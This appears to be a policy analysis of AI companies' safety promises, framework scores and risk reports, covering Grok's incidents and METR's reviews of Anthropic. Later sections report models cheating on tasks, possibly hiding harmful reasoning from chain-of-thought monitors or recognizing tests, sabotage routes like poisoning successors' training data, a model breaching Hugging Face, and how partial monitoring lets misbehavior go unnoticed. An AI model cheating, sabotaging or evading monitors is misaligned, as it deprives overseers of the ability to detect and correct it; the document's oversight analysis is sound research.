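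When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies on a targeted test had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. OpenAI had therefore used the test on at least one major model, so its daily practice had changed to that extent. The lower score is weaker evidence that outcomes improved, because OpenAI designed the test itself and GPT-5 was a new model that might have flattered people less even under the old launch rules.

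Sycophancy remained common across the industry. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models, including OpenAI's, and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants in their experiments also rated flattering answers as better and trusted them more. The study was not designed to test OpenAI's new rules, but it helps explain why those rules are hard to keep, since a company that relies on user trials will keep getting results that favor flattery.

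Customers do not always press for safety, and can even press for the opposite of what a self-review recommends. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The restored model was not the April version that OpenAI had withdrawn, and there are good reasons to let adults choose the software they like.

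### Grok's three scandals

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects. xAI said it had investigated thoroughly and, in a statement printed by VentureBeat, blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's question. Someone had bypassed the company's review process, but xAI did not name the person, publish the change or explain how it had got through. xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change for another incident that February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

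xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders could check only the first, and only in part, because they can read the published prompt but cannot confirm that Grok is running on it.

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The published prompts helped outsiders see part of the reason. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had updated the public instructions over the July 4 weekend to tell Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologized but gave a different explanation, saying an update had introduced "deprecated code" that made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific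 behavior'*). On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix such behavior through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model (quoted in Maginative).

These explanations may all be partly right, but none of them involves a rogue employee. xAI changed the instructions itself, and it said the faulty code arrived in an ordinary update. Even a perfectly enforced rule against unreviewed edits might not have prevented the July posts. The May investigation dealt with how someone got around the review, but it was at least as important to know whether reviewers would reject a dangerous change.

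According to Maginative, the antisemitic posts continued for 16 hours, although monitoring should have helped whatever caused them. It is unclear how many people were watching. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, internal documents reportedly showed that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees (168 hours a week divided by 40), so a team that small could not have provided constant monitoring alone. xAI may have assigned the monitoring to other staff.

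In December 2025 xAI let all users generate and edit images with Grok. Many used it to undress people in photographs, including children. Computer Weekly reported that AI Forensics, a research group, examined posts from the last week of the year and found that over half the images showed people in "minimal attire". Vergnolle, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the number of sexualized images of children at 23,000 or more. xAI had promised two controls on system prompts in May, but neither was designed for this problem.

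X first restricted Grok's image tool to paying users. Virginia's attorney general later alleged that this "simply made that generation profitable". In January 2026, under pressure from European regulators, X announced measures to stop Grok from producing intimate images of real people. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, had already opened an investigation on January 12. Ofcom (2026) called the measures "a welcome development" but continued investigating. The European Commission opened a case on January 26, and an official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

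Journalists could test the new restrictions by using Grok. A Reuters investigation, cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform. These may date from before the restrictions, so they are weaker evidence than newly generated images, but they suggest that the cleanup was incomplete.

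Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that Virginia accuses X of misleading the public about its January changes, because users could still make sexualized images through Grok's separate app and website. The state also quotes the published system prompts, in which xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words like "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. Publishing those prompts was the only promise xAI made in May 2025 that outsiders could check, and Virginia is now using them as evidence against the company.

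xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. It said it takes action against the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards, and notifies the police. The courts have not ruled, and both states rely heavily on news reports.

Regulators' findings so far are modest. While gathering evidence, Ofcom found that some X users who had not verified their age could still see pornography. X changed its systems, and according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed its investigation in October 2026 to illegal content and the handling of complaints, while continuing to monitor the age checks. In the same update, Ofcom said that X had met agreed targets for reviewing reports of hateful and terrorist content faster, according to X's own figures, but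 that it was still concerned about how well X handled such content.

Ofcom is also investigating whether X carried out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission is investigating a similar question under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the platform. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and its controls as adequate. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. The Commission had not decided by December 2026. If X may leave Grok out, a platform could complete its legally required self-review every year without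 examining its most dangerous feature.

### Following a promise without a comparison group

| Promised change | Highest level with public evidence | Who could check | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's governance rules and hotline, 2024 | Procedure | Mainly insiders | Exit paperwork that discouraged criticism came to light |
| OpenAI committee with power to delay releases, 2024 | Procedure | Mainly insiders | Two states included the power in an agreement |
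| OpenAI's sycophancy tests, 2025 | Daily practice | Outsiders could test the models, but not see launch decisions | Better scores on OpenAI's own test |
| xAI's published prompts, 2025 | Daily practice | Anyone, in part | Reporters and Virginia used them as evidence |
| xAI's review of edits and constant monitoring, 2025 | Wording | Only insiders | Antisemitic posts within two months |
| X's limits on images of real people, 2026 | Daily practice, incomplete | Anyone with access to Grok | Reuters still obtained sexualized images |
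| X's corrected age checks, 2026 | Daily practice | Ofcom | Ofcom is still monitoring them |

No one knows how Grok would have behaved in July 2025 if xAI had made no promises in May. The posts might have lasted longer, or reporters might never have seen the instruction about political incorrectness. xAI was also adding features quickly, so a worse scandal could have followed even a good review. OpenAI might have reduced sycophancy even without new launch rules, because the April episode had embarrassed it in front of hundreds of millions of users.

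Virginia argues that most major AI developers, a rough comparison group for xAI, designed their products so that people could not make sexualized images with them. If so, the flood of images was avoidable. But those developers differ from xAI in what they sell and whom they hope to attract, so the comparison is poor evidence about the effect of xAI's self-reviews.

A single case is more useful for tracing how a failure happened. If a company fixes a fault and the next failure has the same cause, the fix probably did not work. If the next failure has a different cause, the fix may have worked, but the review may have been too narrow. Grok's July posts seem to have had a different cause from the May failure, if xAI's account of May is true. OpenAI's post-mortem allows a similar check in the future because it describes precisely how the company came to overrule its testers. An investigator with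 access could look for the next launch where testers and user trials disagreed and find out which the company followed.

Outsiders can test a model's behavior by giving each new version the same prompts and recording the responses. This would show whether flattery or sexualized images became rarer after a company promised to reduce them, but not whether the promise caused the change. Outsiders have no comparable way to test a board committee. Grok's record may therefore look worse than OpenAI's partly because Grok's failures are public, while a safety committee could approve everything put before it for years without anyone outside noticing.

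## What scoring and comparing published safety frameworks shows

OpenAI's safety committee works in private, but the company's safety framework is public. Twelve developers had published such frameworks by the end of 2025, so researchers could grade all the frameworks against one standard and compare each new version with the last.

### How document studies work

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had kept that part of the commitment. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, Apple lowest at 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

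The scorers agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores. Two people who each answered "yes" at random 53 percent of the time would agree on about half, so the scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect ((0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51). Wang and colleagues made their criteria more specific as disagreements came up.

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A company that protects its weights well has good reason not to publish how, but if it publishes nothing, it scores zero, the same as a company with no protection. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence.

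### The study of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of frameworks. It was produced by SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, and grades twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention, 10 for a bare acknowledgment, 50 for a decent account with important gaps, and 100 for exemplary treatment. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning for every score.

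| Part of the framework | Best company | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 51% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8 percent. The *peer ceiling* is the score of an imaginary company that copies the best existing provision on every criterion. If one company scores 50 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 10 and 80, they average 30 and 45, but a company that copied the better provision each time would average 65. The actual ceiling was 51 percent, and Stelling and colleagues conclude from it that companies could write much stronger frameworks now. The exception is risk analysis, where OpenAI alone already reaches the ceiling and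 companies have little left to copy from one another. The methods needed to score higher there may not exist yet.

The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because the best of twelve scores is more likely to be one that the scorers mistakenly set too high. If all twelve companies deserved 25 percent on a criterion, and each had an independent one-in-six chance of mistakenly getting 50, the ceiling would be 50 about 89 percent of the time (1 − (5/6)¹² ≈ 0.89). The best score on 24 of the 65 criteria also belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers count as the frontier. The researchers point out that such companies may find it easier to write ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

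Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, and if all criteria were weighted equally, raising OpenAI's score on three of them from 50 to 75 would reverse the order. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean they were biased, but a company that took SaferAI's advice would naturally do well on SaferAI's criteria.

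The study found that none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Only Anthropic clearly had an executive responsible for the framework, and most pledges to pause contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". METR, which recorded only whether each framework included a given element, found accountability provisions in all twelve. Both results are correct, because METR counts even a vague sentence about oversight, while SaferAI gives it few points.

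xAI shows how far a score can be from conduct. It received 75 percent for its commitment to publish risk information, level with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft for the top score. Yet Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would have reported its test results, despite having promised to share them.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than for outside accountability. Regulators can't verify discretionary promises, and nobody can judge a safeguard that the company hasn't designed yet. This conclusion depends partly on the choice of criteria, since a working document that a company expects to revise will score low on criteria that favor firm public promises. They do not claim that frameworks have to serve outsiders, but legislators in California and Europe have started to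 use them that way.

### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on much more than their frameworks. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 indicators in six domains, including test results, known harms and protections for whistleblowers. Staff collect the evidence, and seven outside experts assign grades in the domains they know. The institute averages these grades into an overall score out of 4.3.

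| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
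| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Some of the changes in scores and grades are artifacts of grading. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in 2026 because its score fell by 0.03, crossing the 2.3 boundary, and the text of the index still lists the grade as C+. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 points and then lost most of that gain within about a year, without the company ever publishing a safety framework. The experts choose their own weights within each domain and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

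xAI's fall has better evidence behind it. Its framework had not changed since August 2025, but reviewers cited Grok's sexualized images and "gaping holes" in xAI's testing for dangerous capabilities. The 2026 edition had also added an indicator for how companies respond to serious incidents, which may have lowered xAI's grade further. A study of the framework alone would have missed all of this. Meta moved up partly because it published a new framework in April 2026 with more detail on how its models might cause harm, although reviewers also criticized Meta for weakening its pledge to pause.

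Anthropic's overall score hardly moved, even though reviewers believed its retreat from its own pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Frameworks are only one of the six domains, so if the retreat lowered Anthropic's grade there by a full step, such as from B to B−, its overall score would fall by only 0.05 (0.3 / 6). Readers who follow only the overall grades would miss one of the most important changes of the year.

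Part of the evidence comes from the companies' own answers to a survey. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. xAI, which had answered in previous years, did not. Since no domain has fixed weights, nobody can calculate how much of a grade depends on the survey. The survey probably matters most in governance, because 16 of its questions concern whistleblowing and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. It should matter least for known harms, where reviewers have public benchmarks and news reports.

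The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also gives credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute itself organized. Companies can therefore raise their grades a little by cooperating or agreeing with the grader. Candor can also attract criticism. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to internal use, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. In its index, the institute told OpenAI to evaluate risks earlier. Companies that disclosed nothing about the timing did not receive this criticism.

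The index and the SaferAI study do not independently confirm each other, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers assign the grades.

### Three revisions compared

Comparing versions of one company's framework avoids some of these problems, because the old text is the standard.

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. By May 2025, the policy had an exception that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

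Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The index's reviewers describe the replacement as a "consideration" of pausing that depends on competitors, which is looser and vaguer. The new version is stricter about disclosure. It requires regular risk reports, and Anthropic added rules for how outside reviewers are chosen, what access they get and what their reviews should contain.

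Anthropic announced that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It explained dropping the pause differently, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for its three small updates of April and May 2026 but not for version 3.0, its largest revision, so readers have to find those changes themselves. It did publish long explanations of its reasoning, which Stelling and colleagues consider an example of how to revise a framework openly.

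In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its December 2023 framework with a second version. The new version added reports on safeguards to the existing reports on capabilities, and according to The Decoder, both form the basis for approving new models. It also paid more attention to misaligned models used inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the ailabwatch newsletter, which follows AI developers, called this much better than the old version's one sentence on alignment.

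OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework by no longer tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the old version's highest threshold for persuasion had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act. That ability alone would no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI also dropped a program to look for new categories of risk and allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

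In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains its reasons for the update and promises a sharper focus on specific risks and "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing them. But ailabwatch found that the safeguards sections did not state how confident OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

**Google DeepMind, September 2025.** Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covers more risks than version 2.0. It adds a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extends the treatment of misalignment and internal use. Most of the weakening that Stelling and colleagues found comes from less precise descriptions of what the company will do.

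| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Revising the safety argument | It "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Monitoring after release | Lists the kinds of evidence to use | "Post-market monitoring" |
| Who decides | Names three councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
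| Competitors | No provision | Can justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors |

The change to the first threshold shows how much deleting a few words can matter. Suppose AI research advances by 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 units in 2025 and 2 units in 2026. Under the old wording, progress has doubled and an outsider can say that the example in the threshold has been met. But the company could use 2025 as its baseline under the new wording and report an increase of only a third.

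Google DeepMind presented version 3.0 as a stronger framework, informed by its experience with earlier versions. That description fits the new topics, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording. They add that the company's internal practice may not have changed.

Comparing versions is becoming harder because OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a second framework written for legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) says its original framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic's legal document covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, whereas its voluntary policy uses the term "catastrophic risk" only for more extreme events, such as threats to humanity's existence. A company can strengthen one document while weakening the other, so readers have to check both.

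### Whether flexible rules hold when they become costly

Defenders of flexible frameworks argue that nobody knows enough about future models to set firm rules for them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy would have stopped training at a certain threshold unless Anthropic could be certain the AI would be safe, which few engineers could honestly promise. A rigid rule can also distort the assessment that triggers it. If finding a dangerous capability would halt a company's most important project, the staff who run the tests will be under pressure not to find one.

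Critics reply that developers will loosen a flexible rule just when it is needed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such pledges worthless. Whether Anthropic broke them is arguable, since the policy had always allowed revisions, but allowing revisions hardly makes the pledge more reliable.

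Uncertainty is a good defense of only some of these changes. It could justify less precise thresholds for biological weapons, because experts do not know exactly which abilities matter. It can't explain why Google DeepMind stopped naming the councils that make its decisions, since the company presumably knows which ones they are. The main reason Anthropic gave for dropping the pause was competition, which may be a sound reason but concerns the disadvantages of keeping the promise rather than uncertainty.

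The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks of several leading developers include some version of a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival does. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one ends up setting the standard for all. A company that refuses the clause may lose business to those that adopt it, which is why the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, as Semafor reports.

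The timing of xAI's revision supports the critics. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, a month after Grok 4's release, omitted those thresholds. The timing is consistent with xAI having removed them because of Grok 4, but doesn't prove it.

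OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is better evidence for the defense. Its framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model that reaches the "Critical" level. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra. OpenAI also suspended about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

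From August 7, OpenAI also monitored Astra whenever the model used tools, with a system that checks every token (a word or part of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI later made this monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, although the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing they need. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Assuming the company's account is accurate, the rule changed daily practice, and following it took considerable resources.

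However, the monitoring came too late for the model that had broken into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because the company had underestimated its abilities. Even if a company follows its rules strictly, a threshold cannot protect anyone from an ability the company has failed to notice.

OpenAI had also begun to rewrite the framework by then. On August 18 it said that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. By early December it had apparently not published the new version. If the new version keeps the monitoring as a firm requirement and leaves the Critical threshold unchanged, it will make August's burdensome precautions a rule. Raising the threshold or making the monitoring optional would weaken the framework soon after it first became burdensome to follow.

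## Companies' risk reports compared with outside reviews of the same evidence

A risk report makes claims about existing models, rather than promises about future ones as a safety framework does, so an outsider who sees the same evidence can check whether the claims follow from it. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's reports. It usually saw a draft first, so it also recorded what Anthropic changed in response.

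### The pilot report on sabotage

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on the *sabotage risk* from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that the models would act harmfully on their own initiative and contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and rated the risk as very low but not negligible. It argued in part that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can search this *chain of thought* for signs of bad intentions.

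Reading a model's chain of thought to catch cheating may be less reliable if training penalized the model for writing down plans to cheat, because the model may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that the reviewers asked Anthropic to confirm, several of them about this problem. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

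This is the most impressive change in any of METR's reviews, because a question from outside led the company to correct what it believed about its own training. Anthropic's staff apparently did not know about the problem, and nothing suggests they were hiding it. A reviewer with only the draft would have had little reason to doubt them.

It is less clear that practice improved. METR had advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, and found it promising that the company suggested steps in that direction. But *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists extensive exposure of models' reasoning to such pressure among the topics of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Either the steps came too late for some of those models or they did not fully work.

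METR listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier version of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the published version. METR calls an issue significant if it casts meaningful doubt on a claim without threatening the report's main conclusion. Some of the final 12 issues were new, and a company can often answer an objection by explaining itself better, so the drop from 23 issues to 12 does not mean that Anthropic fixed half the problems.

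METR could verify only some of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched. By publication it had completed one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

The reviewers' main remaining disagreement was about harmful reasoning that doesn't appear in the chain of thought. A model might learn to automatically hide a bad motive or recognize that it is being tested. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited, and agreed that the risk was low.

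### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

On February 11, 2026, Anthropic gave METR a draft of a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The draft again rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic its criticisms two weeks later, and Anthropic produced a revised report on March 3.

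METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant issues and six minor ones that METR dropped because Anthropic revised the report. For example, Anthropic had assumed in the first draft that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR pointed out that they could also come from earlier stages. Anthropic had also not stated in testable form which abilities a model would need for sabotage. All eight issues concerned the report's argument, so Anthropic could address them by revising the text, without changing how it ran its models.

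METR still had two main disagreements with Anthropic after the revision. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous goals, found none, and claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. METR was uncertain about that claim because it expected the model to recognize many of the tests as artificial and knew of misbehavior that made it doubt the tests were sensitive enough. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, although its methods for the two were not identical. The other disagreement was about the model's abilities, which Anthropic had judged mainly from a small staff survey.

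Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that its own experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at covert sabotage than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to suspect unnoticed mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

One of METR's recommendations would have changed daily practice. Anthropic was monitoring about 10 percent of activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and METR advised it to get closer to 100 percent. If a model misbehaved in ten sessions and the company monitored a random tenth of all sessions, the model would escape notice about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), even if the monitor never missed anything it saw. Whether Anthropic followed this advice would be better evidence about its practice than all eight of the dropped issues.

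METR (2026) recommends starting with its review of the February 11 draft. That is good advice for anyone judging self-reviews, because a review of only the corrected text would make the company's unaided work look better than it was.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating, but it was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### The survey of sixteen employees

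METR was more critical of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered models automating research and development. If AI could do the work of AI researchers, more dangerous models might arrive faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe as very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research.

Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability were no longer useful because its models already did so well on them. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, the one METR had criticized in March. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

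METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes two problems with the survey as significant. One was that the most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same result as fifteen who put it at 1 percent, but a 40 percent chance is far too high to support a rating of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write in any number.

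METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge how AI affects their work. In a randomized trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Employees might be even worse at guessing what a model could achieve with better software, especially if they had not used the model much.

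METR considered the other faults less serious, but they tended to push the result in the same direction. At first, 11 of the 16 employees answered "unlikely", three thought a drop-in replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five directly and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more skeptical on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But a follow-up limited to those five could reduce the number of worried employees but not increase it, even if some of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question.

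Anthropic wrongly counted one of these five people as a "no", though that person never directly answered the question after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not say.

Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the results to help rule a higher danger level in or out, and it put the key question in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The sample was small, too. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had sincerely answered "unlikely", up to about 17 percent of its researchers could have disagreed, at the usual 95 percent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17).

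Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could replace researchers entirely, and research could speed up dramatically long before that. METR gave the example of AI systems that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyze the results while people only choose the direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to explain why AI research would be automated earlier than other dangerous fields, such as biology, instead of assuming it.

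METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It based its agreement on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science. Much of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but METR considered the company's evidence for it too weak.

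METR expected Anthropic to respond by mentioning the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. With those changes, METR had no remaining issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it still objected to the reasoning. The revisions could make the report's description of the weak survey more accurate, but they would not strengthen the survey itself.

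### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. According to a blog post on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It rated the risk from automated research as low too, but with noticeably less confidence than before. It also disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its automated filters against chemical and biological weapons.

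These disclosures are evidence that self-reviews can do more than reaffirm what a company was already doing. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of risk reports, wrote that Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review of the report.

METR reviewed two parts of the report very differently. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review of the misalignment section as "relatively lightweight", since they had only the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers with only a report can notice a bad inference or a missing argument, but they would probably not have discovered the training pressure on Opus 4, which Anthropic found because METR asked a question and the company went back to check.

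For the section on automated research, METR had months of access to other internal material. The main issue was an early warning threshold that Anthropic had rewritten since its February report, according to the later report's table of contents. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, its models improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

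Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

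A rough calculation supports METR. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the error is symmetrical with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), there is a 46 percent chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance somewhat. Still, a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" would hardly guess that the company was so close to its own threshold. The public sentence was defensible but left out most of the company's uncertainty, which only a reviewer who had both versions could point out.

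In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

METR published that review together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and let it interview researchers. METR did not ask to use the models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times as fast.

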